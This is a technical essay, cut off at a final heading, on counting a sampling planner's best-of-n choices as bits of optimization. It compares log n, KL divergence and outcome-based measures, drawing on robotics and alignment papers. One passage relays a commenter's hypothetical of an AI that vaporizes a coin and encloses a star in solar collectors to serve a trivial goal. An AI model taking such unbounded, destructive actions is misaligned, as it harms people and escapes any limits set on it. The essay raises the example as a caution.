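# Counting a planner's samples as bits of optimization

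## Planning by drawing action sequences and keeping the best

Model predictive control is a family of methods for controlling a machine using a model of how it behaves. A computer predicts the results of different action sequences over the next stretch of time, carries out the first part of the best one it finds, and then plans again. The idea dates from the late 1960s, and engineers have since applied it to chemical and nuclear plants, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. Some versions use derivatives to find a good sequence. Others draw a batch of sequences at random, simulate each one, and keep the best.

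People who study optimization in the abstract often count keeping the best of n guesses as about log n bits of selection. The figure is attractive because n is one of the planner's settings, so nobody has to measure anything. Whether it means what it seems to mean depends on how the planner works, what a bit is, and what options the planner is choosing between.

### One control step, and then the loop

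Take a four-legged robot partway up a slope. At each control step its planner does the following:

1. It observes the current state: joint angles, body position, velocities.
2. It draws n candidates. A candidate is a whole sequence of future actions, and the number of actions in it is the horizon, H. The probability distribution from which the candidates come is the proposal.
3. It simulates every candidate from the observed state and gives each a score. (Robotics papers usually speak of a cost to minimize; the score is that cost with the sign reversed.)
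4. It keeps the candidate with the highest score and throws the other n − 1 away.
5. It executes the first action of the kept candidate.

The robot has now moved, probably not quite as the model predicted, and the remaining H − 1 actions were planned from an outdated state. So the planner re-plans by returning to the first operation with the new state. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, describes the same cycle for the whole family of methods, regardless of which optimizer they use.

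If the n candidates are independent draws from the proposal, the fourth operation is exactly best-of-n selection. Honda calls a planner that does this once per step, with no refinement, "random shooting". He rates it poorly because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, which is large when a plan has many actions, each made of many motor commands.

### Predictive sampling

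The simplest real planner of this kind works better than that warning suggests. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a teaching baseline but found it surprisingly competitive with planners that use derivatives. The paper came with a free software package, built on the MuJoCo physics simulator, that includes the planner. It demonstrated the planner on three simulated tasks, which were getting a humanoid to stand up and stay up, moving a quadruped over uneven ground, and turning a cube to a requested orientation with a robot hand. In each task the planner compared only ten candidates per round. The horizons were 23, 35 and 25 time steps, and each round of planning took between 1 and 20 milliseconds.

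Ten guesses can be enough for a humanoid with 21 motor commands per time step, partly because the planner draws only a few control points and runs a smooth curve, a spline, through them. With three control points, a candidate for the humanoid takes 63 random numbers instead of the 483 needed to draw 23 actions separately. Predictive sampling also keeps its current best plan and generates new candidates by adding Gaussian noise of fixed size to it. Each round therefore builds on the earlier ones and only has to correct for what has changed. Howell and colleagues compare this to surfing rather than mountain climbing, because the planner only has to stay near the best possible plan as it moves, without ever reaching it.

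*An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pure random search from local search. Pure random search draws every point from a distribution that doesn't depend on earlier draws. Local search draws points around the latest estimate and moves only when a draw improves on it. Predictive sampling is a form of local search, so the bits counted for choosing among its ten candidates are relative to a proposal that earlier selection has already shaped.

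One of the ten candidates is the current plan, unperturbed, so each round has only nine fresh draws. The planner therefore never switches to a plan that the model scores below the current one, and it sometimes changes nothing. This makes it close to best-of-n with n = 10, but not exactly the same. The software also doesn't execute exactly one action per plan. One process keeps reading the current action from the stored plan while another keeps improving the plan, each at its own speed. The five operations above simplify this loop, and the mathematics describes the simplified version.

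Two better-known relatives use their candidates differently. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all n candidates, giving more weight to high scorers, while the cross-entropy method refits its proposal to an elite group of top scorers. For both, log n is only an upper limit on how sharply one round can select among the candidates. For example, an elite of 100 out of 1,000 is a one-in-ten selection, so it counts as log 10, not log 1,000.

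MPPI does approach best-of-n at one end of its range. A setting called the temperature controls how unequal the weights are, and at low temperature nearly all the weight falls on the single best candidate. Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Do My Samples Help?*, saw this on a pushing task, where MPPI became competitive as its effective sample size approached one and its update came to resemble that of predictive sampling. (Howell and colleagues describe their method as MPPI with infinite temperature. In Honda's convention, which is also that of Jordana and colleagues, the matching limit is zero.)

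Dierking and colleagues also show how far n has risen on current hardware. They ran predictive sampling on a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block after a moving target, drawing 9,600 candidates ten times a second. In another condition, the planner again ran 9,600 simulations but tested only 600 candidates, each from 16 guesses about the block's true position. Only the 600 candidates count toward n. The repeated simulations make each candidate's score more reliable, and setting n to the total number of simulations would overstate the selection by four bits.

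### Bits, nats and divergence

An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Learning that a fair coin fell heads gives one bit, because the probability was 1/2, and learning that three fair coins all fell heads gives three, because the probability was 1/8. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.443 bits.

Selection seldom produces a certain result, so the useful quantity compares two whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

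D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities, averaged under P. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Let Q be the throw of one fair die. If P is a die that always shows six, the divergence is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If P is a die that shows only even faces, each equally often, the divergence is exactly one bit, since every face that can still appear has doubled in probability. The order matters. Swap P and Q in the first example and the divergence is infinite, because the fair die produces faces that the fixed one never could.

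If we throw two fair dice and keep the higher, a six turns up 11 times in 36 instead of 6, and a one turns up only once in 36. The divergence of this distribution from a single fair throw is 0.265 bits, or 0.184 nats. This is an example of best-of-2 selection, for which the estimate log₂ 2 is a full bit. So the exact divergence from keeping the best of n samples is less than log n, and much less when n is small.

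In a planner, P is the distribution of the chosen plan and Q is the proposal distribution. From here on, "selection bits" means the divergence between them, which measures how far choosing has moved the distribution of plans.

Following these bits through a control loop relies mainly on two facts about KL divergence. The first is the chain rule. The divergence of a pair of variables equals the divergence of the first variable plus the average divergence of the second given the first, with the average taken under P. Suppose the first die is the higher of two throws, as above, and someone then sets a second die to six whenever the first shows six, and otherwise rolls it fairly. The first die contributes 0.265 bits. The second contributes 2.58 bits in 11 cases out of 36 and nothing in the others, which averages to 0.790 bits. The pair therefore diverges from two fair, independent dice by 1.055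 bits. The rule extends to any number of variables in sequence.

The other fact is the data-processing inequality. If P and Q go through the same process, the divergence between the resulting distributions is at most the divergence between P and Q. The process may be a rule, a noisy motor or part of the physical world. For the kept die, the divergence falls from 0.265 bits to 0.189 if the result is reported only as high (four to six) or low, and to about 0.02 if it is reported only as odd or even. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) derive the inequality from the chain rule, and notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list both among the basic properties of divergence.

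### Selection inside a controller

The dice are a fair model of what happens among the candidates but a poor model of what happens to the robot, because it can't redo its actions. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, made the relevant distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), arguing that the word "optimizer" covers two different things.

A selection process can try any element of its search space, measure how good it is, and discard it, losing only the effort of evaluating it. Only the final output counts. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries one setting after another and returns a good one at the end. A control process follows a single path. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and fins. Each adjustment affects which adjustments remain available, and the missile can't go back to compare alternatives. It also hits a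 small target, but the target is small relative to paths the missile never took.

That difference affects how we measure optimization. A selection process has explicit alternatives, so we can compare its output with an element picked at random. For a control process, someone has to specify what would have happened without it, and Demski points out that this unoptimized baseline is not obvious. For the robot on the slope, the baseline might be switched-off motors, random motor commands or last year's planner, and each gives a different result.

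A planner that keeps the best of n candidate action sequences both selects and controls. It selects within a control step, where it scores each candidate independently and never executes the ones it rejects. It controls across steps, because it executes each chosen action once, and that action determines the state from which the next n candidates start. Demski likewise treats chess programs as controllers with a search inside, and calls this pattern the best known way to build powerful controllers. He adds that one should judge the search by how well it picks high-value options within its model, and the controller by how well it performs in the real environment. A planner with a bad model can therefore select very well and still control very poorly.

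Demski was not satisfied with his own distinction between selection and control. He tried defining it by the quality of feedback, and by whether every intermediate result matters or only the last, but found awkward cases for both definitions. Natural selection, for example, looks like selection to him, yet it runs "online", with each generation living through its own trial. He eventually leaned towards treating selection and control as two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. That reading fits the planner well. Log n comes from analysing the planner as selection, but people quote it to answer questions about control.

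### A million random tries

Counting samples as bits of optimization can be traced to a definition from the wiki of Less Wrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, which Stuart Armstrong quotes in *How to measure optimisation power*. Under this definition, a solution has log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits of optimization if finding one at least as good would take a million random tries. The definition follows Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which starts from the result and measures how improbable anything at least that good would be.

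The log n rule reverses this statement, starting from the number of tries rather than from a finished solution. If a planner makes a million tries and keeps the best, the result will on average sit at about the top one-millionth of the distribution it came from, so it seems to count as the same 19.9 bits. By the same reasoning, ten candidates give 3.3 bits, 9,600 give 13.2, and each doubling of n adds one bit.

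Armstrong quoted the definition to criticize it, objecting first that nobody had said what a random try is. For the planner, a random try is a draw from the proposal. In predictive sampling, the proposal surrounds a plan that already keeps the humanoid on its feet, so a random draw makes it stand slightly more clumsily rather than twitch at random. The 3.3 bits therefore measure an advantage over draws that are already fairly good.

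He also objected that the number measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A commenter under his post gave an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit gets a solution from the better half, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter did not count this against the measure, because the problem determines how rank translates into value, and that seems right. But it does mean that even an exact count of candidates can't replace knowledge of the task.

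Counting bits is difficult for a planner in a loop even before considering value. Predictive sampling chooses among ten candidates every 20 milliseconds, or fifty times a second. At 3.3 bits per choice, a humanoid that stands still for one minute appears to have used almost 10,000 bits of optimization, enough to pick out one possibility in about 2^10,000. It remains to be explained how the bits from separate choices add up when each choice covers H actions but the robot executes only one, and how the correct total relates to what the robot achieves.

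## How many bits one choice among n candidates carries

Keeping the best of ten candidates moves the distribution of plans by about 2.0 bits, less than log₂ 10, which is about 3.3 bits. The shift would be 3.3 bits if the winner always came from the top tenth of the proposal, but all ten candidates miss the top tenth more than a third of the time. A short calculation gives the exact value without any facts about the robot, its task or its score.

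### The rank of the winner

Best-of-n uses scores only to order the candidates, so we can replace each score with a rank. A candidate's rank, u, is the share of the proposal's draws that score below it. A plan with u = 0.9 beats nine draws in ten. If no two plans tie, a new draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all draws lie in the top tenth, a hundredth in the top hundredth, and so on.

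The winner's rank lies below u only when all n ranks do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). The rank of a fresh draw has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is the factor by which selection changes the probability of a plan with rank u. With ten candidates, the factor is 10 at u = 1, 1 at u = 0.774, and about 0.02 for a plan of median quality. Selection therefore makes plans in the top 23% more likely and all others less likely.

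The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this factor over the winner's own distribution:

D = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log[n·u^(n−1)] du = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u].

That leaves the winner's average log u. For a fresh draw, −log u behaves like a random waiting time with a mean of 1 (an exponential variable). The winner has the highest u and therefore the shortest of n such waits, and the shortest of n independent waits has a mean of 1/n. So E[log u] = −1/n, and

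D = log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive the formula the same way in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* and give 0.193 nats for n = 2. Choosing the higher of two dice gave slightly less, 0.184 nats, because dice can tie.

### Three quantities, all called log n bits

People use "log n bits" for at least three different things, and the formula above matches only one of them.

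The simplest measure is the information in the winner's index. Every position on the list of n candidates is equally likely to win, so telling someone who already has the list which one the planner kept takes log₂ n bits. This number doesn't depend on how good the choice was. It would be the same if the planner picked a candidate at random, which would leave the distribution of plans unchanged.

Any rule for choosing among n draws can make a plan, or any set of plans, at most n times as likely, and the logarithm of that factor is again log₂ n. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) proves this in two lines and uses it to limit how often a language model reproduces protected text. The planner can only keep a plan that it drew, and the chance of drawing a given plan at least once in n tries is at most n times its chance in a single try. The limit doesn't depend on the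 length of the plan or on the scores. If one draw in a million would make the robot fall in a way its model can't predict, keeping one of 1,000 candidates raises the risk to at most one in a thousand, however misleading the scores are.

The KL divergence is lower because it averages over every candidate the planner might keep, including those from rounds in which the whole batch was mediocre.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's index (bits) | Largest factor on a plan's probability | The same factor in bits | KL divergence (bits) |
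|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 10,000 | 13.29 | 11.85 |

The difference between log n and the winner's KL divergence from a single draw approaches one nat, or 1.44 bits, as n grows. By the chain rule, this difference is information about the plans the planner discards. If the planner moves the winner to the front of the batch, the rearranged batch diverges from n fresh draws by exactly log n, because only one in n fresh batches already has its best plan in front. That total is the winner's own divergence plus a contribution from the n − 1 losers, which must all rank below the winner. If a fresh draw ranks below the winner with probability u, each loser contributes log(1/u), and the losers' expected total is (n − 1)/n nats.

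Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a formula for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes both figures. A parameter sets how much weight the largest probability ratios get. At 1, the measure is the KL divergence. At 2, it is one bit less than log n when n is large, and as the parameter grows without limit, it approaches log n. The defensible answers therefore span about 1.4 bits, depending on whether we care about the average choice or the most extreme one.

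This difference is small next to 10 or 13 bits, but the scale is logarithmic, so a planner needs about 2.7 times as many candidates as log n implies to reach a given KL divergence.

### An upper bound that passed for an equation

Papers on language models have used the formula since at least 2020, because those models can also draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao explained it in *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, an April 2022 post for OpenAI, where they presented KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". They wrote that a naive guess for best-of-n would be log n, since the method roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, and gave the exact answer as log n − (n − 1)/n. They used this to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which had typically taken their models about 10 nats from the starting point before the true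 objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to go as far. (Without the correction, the figure would be about 22,000.) They also warned that "not all nats are equal", since two methods can move a distribution equally far and gain different amounts.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), one of the best-known papers to use the formula, studied how such gains turn into losses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists that paper among six works that treat the formula as an equation, then proves that the formula is only an upper bound.

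Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin. Heads scores 1, tails scores 0, and we keep the best of n tosses. The result is tails only if every toss is tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of heads approaches 1 and the divergence from a fair coin approaches one bit. It can't exceed one bit, because selection can at most double the probability of heads. The formula exceeds one bit from n = 5 onward, and at n = 1,000 it gives 8.52 bits when the true value is still one.

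The proof of the bound generalizes this. When items have their own probabilities, each one covers an interval of ranks from a to b whose width is its probability. Best-of-n returns the item with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. In the continuous calculation, the factor n·u^(n−1) rises across that interval, but a single item has only one probability, so the factor is averaged over the interval. Averaging flattens the distribution, which reduces its divergence from the proposal. Mroueh derives the same bound from the data-processing inequality by treating the item as a coarser version of a continuous rank. He also shows that the bound is exact when each output has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

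Beirami and colleagues show that if no plan has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is much less than 1, which means the batch is unlikely to contain the same plan twice. For ten candidates, the error is at most 0.1 nats if no plan has a probability above 1 in 1,800.

This condition is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. With L equally likely items, repeats become common once n reaches the square root of L, yet Beirami and colleagues' plots show the true divergence staying close to the formula until n is near L, where the divergence levels off. With 1,000 equally likely plans, best-of-1,000 falls only about 0.06 bits short of the formula. Best-of-10,000 essentially reaches the ceiling of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, while the formula gives 11.85.

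When the items have unequal probabilities, the curve rises in steps. Another of their examples has five items, the best of which has a probability of only one in 10,000. With a few dozen draws, the selected item is almost always the best of the four common ones, and the divergence stays at about two bits. It starts to rise again when n is large enough to find the rare item, and ends at 13.3 bits. A robot could behave like this if its ordinary candidates were all variations on shuffling forward and a rare one stepped over the obstacle. Between a few dozen candidates and a few thousand, the extra draws would add almost no selection.

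Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs only the probability of the selected item. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but they have not proved it.

### When a planner's candidates tie

The formula can be inexact even for a planner that adds Gaussian noise to its commands and so never draws the same plan twice. Different plans can get the same score, and the plans it simulates may be less varied than the ones it drew.

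Ties for the highest score matter most. Suppose the score stops improving once a block is within a centimetre of its target, and a quarter of all draws get it there. These plans all score the same, so selection can make each of them at most four times as likely, and the divergence never exceeds two bits. With ten candidates it is 1.71 bits, where the formula gives 2.02, and with 1,000 candidates it is two bits, where the formula gives 8.52. For a finite pool of m items, Choi and colleagues state that the divergence cannot exceed log(m/n_top) if n_top items share the highest score.

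Clipping can have the same effect. If the best action is full throttle and noise pushes 30% of the draws past the throttle's limit, a planner that clips them gets that same action 30% of the time, so its choice can't carry more than 1.74 bits. This requires a plan made of very few numbers. Two of the humanoid's candidates, which have 63 numbers each, are identical only if clipping removes every difference between them.

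Ties at the bottom are far less harmful. Suppose a share c of the draws end in a crash, all with the same lowest score. Summing over the crashes and the rest of the distribution shows that the divergence is exactly the formula multiplied by 1 − cⁿ, the probability that at least one candidate survives. With ten candidates and a crash rate of one half, selection keeps 99.9% of its bits, because having fewer survivors to choose from removes one bit and avoiding the crash adds one. The count collapses only when nearly everything crashes. At a crash rate of 90% the ten candidates carry 1.32 bits, and at 99% they carry 0.19.

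When candidates are nearly identical, the formula is still correct but not very informative, because KL divergence doesn't depend on how far apart the plans are. A thousand plans that differ only slightly in every command are still a thousand different plans, and choosing the best carries the full 8.52 bits. The data-processing inequality gives a better idea of what such a choice decides. If all that matters is whether the robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right, and half the draws go each way, the choice carries at most one bit about that, whatever n is.

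Finally, the formula requires independent draws from a single proposal, but predictive sampling's tenth candidate is the unperturbed current plan. A purely Gaussian proposal gives any exact plan zero probability, so the divergence from that proposal is infinite for a planner that sometimes keeps the current plan. The natural fix is to measure divergence from a random pick among the ten candidates, which returns the current plan one time in ten. The divergence is then 2.04 bits, close to the formula's value, if the current plan always loses, and the full 3.32 bits if it always wins, although the planner has changed nothing in that case. The limit of log n still holds because it applies to any choice among n candidates, but the formula's smaller figure does not.

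### Drawing until a candidate is good enough

Instead of fixing n, a planner could set a threshold and keep drawing until a candidate reaches it. Let w be the probability that a single draw passes. The planner never keeps a plan below the threshold, and every plan that passes becomes 1/w times as likely. Because this factor is the same for every passing plan, the KL divergence is exactly log(1/w). Hilton and Gao use the same case to explain what the divergence means. If you take the first sample that falls in some set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability.

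Sampling until a candidate passes a threshold takes 1/w draws on average, where w is the fraction of candidates that pass. If one in 1,000 passes, this gives 9.97 bits for an average of 1,000 draws, compared with 8.52 bits for choosing the best of a fixed batch of 1,000. The threshold rule gives more bits because it continues until a candidate passes, whereas best-of-1,000 stops after 1,000 draws even if none is in the top thousandth, which happens 37% of the time.

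Beirami and colleagues found that drawing until a threshold reaches a higher score for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n beats more of the proposal's own draws for a given KL divergence. For a robot, timing probably decides which method to use. The threshold rule has no upper limit on its draws, and with w = 1/1,000 it needs more than 3,000 of them about one time in twenty. A controller that must act every 20 milliseconds can't wait for that, but it can plan with a fixed n and give up the 1.44 bits.

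In practice nobody knows w in advance, but the number of draws, M, contains information about it. Beirami and colleagues prove that the harmonic number

H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

estimates the divergence in nats without bias, with H₀ = 0 when the first draw passes. The reason is a standard series, log(1/w) = Σ (1 − w)ᵏ/k. The term (1 − w)ᵏ is the probability that the first k draws all fail. So if we add 1/k for every k-th failure, the average total is log(1/w).

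The more obvious estimate, log M, is too low on average, by about 0.58 nats (0.83 bits) when w is small, because early successes lower the logarithm more than long waits raise it. The harmonic number corrects for this, but an estimate from a single run is still unreliable. For rare successes, the estimate's standard deviation is about 1.85 bits, so a run that took 1,000 draws, for which the estimate is 10.8 bits, could easily have come from a threshold of 9 or 12 bits. Averaging the estimates from 100 runs at the same threshold reduces the standard deviation to about 0.2 bits.

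### Why each further bit doubles the work

One more bit means aiming at a set of plans half as large. Independent draws from a fixed proposal don't use the results of earlier draws, so hitting a set half as large takes twice as many draws on average. This is exact for the threshold rule, where halving w adds one bit and doubles the average number of draws. For best-of-n, going from n to 2n adds 1 − 0.72/n bits, so the first doubling adds only 0.28 bits and later ones add almost a whole bit.

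Vijayavallabh's limit applies to every possible rule for choosing within the batch, so a better rule can't remove the need for many draws. Making a set of plans with probability 1/2ᵇ come up half the time takes at least 2ᵇ⁻¹ draws.

A KL divergence of 20 bits from a single choice needs about 2.85 million candidates. Dierking and colleagues' robot arm simulates 9,600 candidates ten times a second, so it would need half a minute to simulate that many, far too long for a task with a moving target. A choice among 9,600 candidates carries at most 11.8 bits, and doubling the arm's computing power would add one more.

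Enlarging the batch takes too many draws to be a practical way to gain more bits. The planner can instead improve its proposal, as predictive sampling does, so that good plans are no longer rare among the draws. It can also choose many times in succession. Beirami and colleagues' bound for selection in consecutive blocks grows in proportion to the number of blocks, as does the number of draws.

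## Measuring optimization by the outcome instead of the count

Selection bits depend only on how the planner chose, so they are the same whether the robot climbs the slope or falls down it. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition instead measures how unlikely a result at least as good would have been without an optimizer, regardless of how the search was done.

### The share of outcomes at least as good

The definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. If there are finitely many, we can simply count them. To score an outcome x, count the outcomes that rank at least as high (including x itself), divide by the total, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

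outcome bits of x = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x ÷ all outcomes).

If a robot gets the second-best of eight possible results, two of the eight are at least that good, so it scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The best result scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which is rarely realistic for a machine. The usual version therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer:

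outcome bits of x = −log₂ P(the default gives something at least as good as x).

Two bits now mean that the default would do this well one time in four. Yudkowsky also allows for this version, describing the number as how surprised you would be by the outcome if you believed there was no optimizer. When an optimizer's outcomes vary, we can average its score over them.

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair adapts the measure to systems that change over time. He calls the outcome bits of a single state its absolute optimization. The difference in bits between two states is their relative optimization, which is positive if the system has moved up the ranking and negative if it has moved down. Moving from the median state (1 bit) to the edge of the top sixteenth (4 bits) is 3 bits of relative optimization.

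This works badly for a humanoid that only has to stand still, because its state after a minute ranks no higher than its state at the start. Altair lets the default distribution change with time, which can solve this. If the default is to leave the motors off, standing is almost certain at the first instant and almost impossible ten seconds later, so the same posture goes from nearly 0 bits to many.

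Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page of definitions from a group that works on agent foundations, reserves "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics. Yudkowsky uses the phrase for the total number of bits. A commenter under his post pointed out that a machine that scores 3 bits for solving one puzzle then scores 6 for solving two, as if using it twice had made it more powerful. Dovetail's definition avoids this because the machine's rate stays the same.

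### Choosing the default

Altair's example of a difficult default is a rocket that carries rock samples from another planet back to Earth. We could compare its arrival with a random position in the space containing both planets, with all outcomes that release the same energy from the fuel, or with all orbits of that energy that pass through the launch site. Each gives a different number of bits. Altair concludes that there is not always a clear, objective choice of default, and that the more you assume you know about a system, the less its success will surprise you.

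For the robot on the slope, the choice of default can change the result a lot. Suppose random motor commands would get it to the top as quickly in one run out of a billion, and last year's planner would do so in one run out of four. The same climb is then worth about 30 bits measured against random commands and 2 bits measured against last year's planner.

Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the search space. One of them gave the example of searching for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Raising the limit on program length from one gigabyte to ten hardly changes the search, but if we rank programs by length and count them all equally, it adds 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution. A default distribution that gives the useless long programs almost no probability removes this problem, but someone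 still has to justify that distribution.

The default describes a world without the optimizer, so knowing more about a robot needn't make the outcome it achieves any more likely under the default. Some people have worried that the measure disappears under full knowledge, because a robot's success doesn't surprise me if I know exactly what it will do. That worry overlooks the robot's absence from the default. We can estimate the default by running the same situation many times with the optimizer removed.

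Removing an optimizer is hard when its boundaries are unclear. A sampling planner is an unusually easy case because selection happens in one identifiable operation. We can leave the proposal, the simulator and the robot unchanged, and keep a random candidate at each step instead of the best one. This random-pick baseline isolates the effect of choosing the best candidate. It doesn't measure how much the whole controller achieves; random commands or switched-off motors may be a better baseline for that.

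### Whether value belongs in bits

Because outcome bits depend only on how results are ranked, a bad gamble can score higher than a better safe option. Suppose the default gives results worth 0, 3 and 4 with equal probability. A robot that always gets the 3 scores 0.58 bits. A robot that gets the 4 half the time and the 0 otherwise averages 0.79 bits, although its results are worth only 2 on average.

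The score becomes unreliable if we calculate it from the share of the default's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good, instead of from their probability. Utilities have no natural zero, so we measure each value from the worst outcome. If the default gives 0, 1 and 10 with equal probability, getting the 10 scores 0.14 bits, because that outcome already accounts for ten elevenths of the default's average. If the 10 becomes 1,000, the score falls to about 0.001 bits. If we then add an outcome worth minus a million that never happens, the score rises to 1.58 bits.

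Another approach gives every outcome a target probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility, and scores an action by how well its results match that target. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference between their expected utilities. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary too. Doubling every utility doubles this difference in bits without changing any preference.

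If a score must rise whenever expected utility rises, and the score of a gamble must be the average of the scores of its outcomes, then the score can only be expected utility itself, shifted and rescaled. We could drop the averaging condition and use the smallest KL divergence from the default that would produce expected utility at least as high. Or we could report the improvement in standard deviations of the default instead of bits. For a robot, it is probably clearer to report the rank in bits and the value in its own units, such as metres or seconds.

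### The outcome bits of one best-of-n choice

We can compare the two measures if we use the proposal as the default and assume that the score is the true value. Yudkowsky notes that one can rate a plan like an outcome, by how improbably good it is among all possible plans. If a share u of the proposal's draws rank below the winner, a share 1 − u are at least as good, so the winner has −log(1 − u) nats of optimization.

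For a fresh draw, −log(1 − u) is an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1, just as −log u is, but the winner now has the longest of n waits instead of the shortest. Picture n alarm clocks, each set to ring after an independent wait of this kind. The first rings after 1/n on average. The other n − 1 clocks are then as good as new, because an exponential wait has no memory, so the next rings after a further 1/(n − 1). The last clock takes 1 more on average. Adding these up gives the expected outcome bits of best-of-n:

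E[−log(1 − u)] = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n = H_n nats.

Mroueh makes the same change from scores to exponential variables in his proof of the bound on KL divergence. The harmonic number also appeared in the estimate for drawing candidates until one passes a threshold.

For n = 1,000, H_n is 7.49 nats, or 10.80 bits. This is more than log₂ 1,000, which seems too high for a choice among 1,000 candidates. It is higher because a single draw with no selection already scores H₁ = 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. Altair similarly noted in a footnote that a random state has an even chance of ranking above the median, so the "default" amount of optimization is in some sense one bit, though he felt it should be zero. (One bit is the median score of a random state, while 1.44 is the mean.) He compared the problem to voltage, where only differences matter. A fair comparison therefore subtracts the 1.44 bits.

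| Candidates (n) | log₂ n | KL divergence (bits) | Expected outcome bits | Outcome bits minus 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.16 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.23 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 7.48 | 6.04 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 | 9.36 |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 11.85 | 14.12 | 12.68 |

For large n, the corrected figure is about 0.61 bits below log₂ n and 0.83 bits above the KL divergence. If the planner keeps drawing until a candidate lands in the top share w, the corrected figure and the KL divergence both equal exactly log₂(1/w).

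Ties reduce the amount to subtract. If we toss three fair coins and rank the results by the number of heads, as in one of Altair's examples, three heads score 3 bits, two heads score 1, one head scores 0.19 and no heads score 0. The average over the eight equally likely results is 0.82 bits, so we subtract that amount for this task.

### Where count and outcome come apart

Suppose half of all plans get the robot past an obstacle, and nothing else matters. Every success then scores one outcome bit, whether the planner drew one candidate or a million. A random plan averages half a bit, so selection can raise the average by at most another half bit. If the score also ranks successful plans by smoothness, the number of selection bits keeps growing with n, but most of them come from selecting for smoothness, which doesn't affect the outcome.

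A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of solar collectors around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. One bit is a reasonable description of how surprising the result is. The commenter meant the example as a criticism, but it is a warning against using the score to judge what the AI did along the way.

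A good proposal produces the opposite disagreement, with more outcome bits than selection bits. Suppose an engineer tunes the proposal until its draws have the same distribution of outcomes as the best millionth of random motor commands. A planner that executes a single draw does no selecting, so it has zero selection bits. Measured against random commands, its result averages 21.4 outcome bits, of which 19.9 come from being in the top millionth and 1.44 from its position within that group. A planner that drew random commands would need about 1.5 million candidates to match that average.

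The engineer is the obvious candidate for the source of those 21 bits. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, in advance, while Deep Blue had to optimize every game separately. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about results that Einstein can't, without being any cleverer. The outcome measure can't distinguish searching for a result from having the password. The stored plan in predictive sampling plays a role similar to the password's.

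Luck can also produce a high score. A random draw reaches b outcome bits or more with probability 1/2ᵇ, so one in 1,000 reaches 9.97 bits without any selection. For this reason, one commenter proposed averaging the score over everything the optimizer might have produced and treating the score from a single occasion as a separate quantity. Averaging matters even when a planner does select, because the outcome bits of a best-of-1,000 choice have a standard deviation of 1.85 bits, which makes a single result a poor guide to how many candidates the planner compared.

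A surprisingly good result is also not always evidence of an optimizer. Another commenter compared the measure to a p-value, which uses the probability of getting a result at least this extreme rather than the probability of the result itself. If every optimizer we might meet would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none was present. Similarly, a plan exactly at the edge of the top 1/32 scores 5 bits, but a planner that picks the best of 1,000 samples would almost never return a plan ranked that low. Judged by the probability density at that rank, the plan is about 60 billion times more likely to come from a single random draw than from that planner.

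### What a bit is worth

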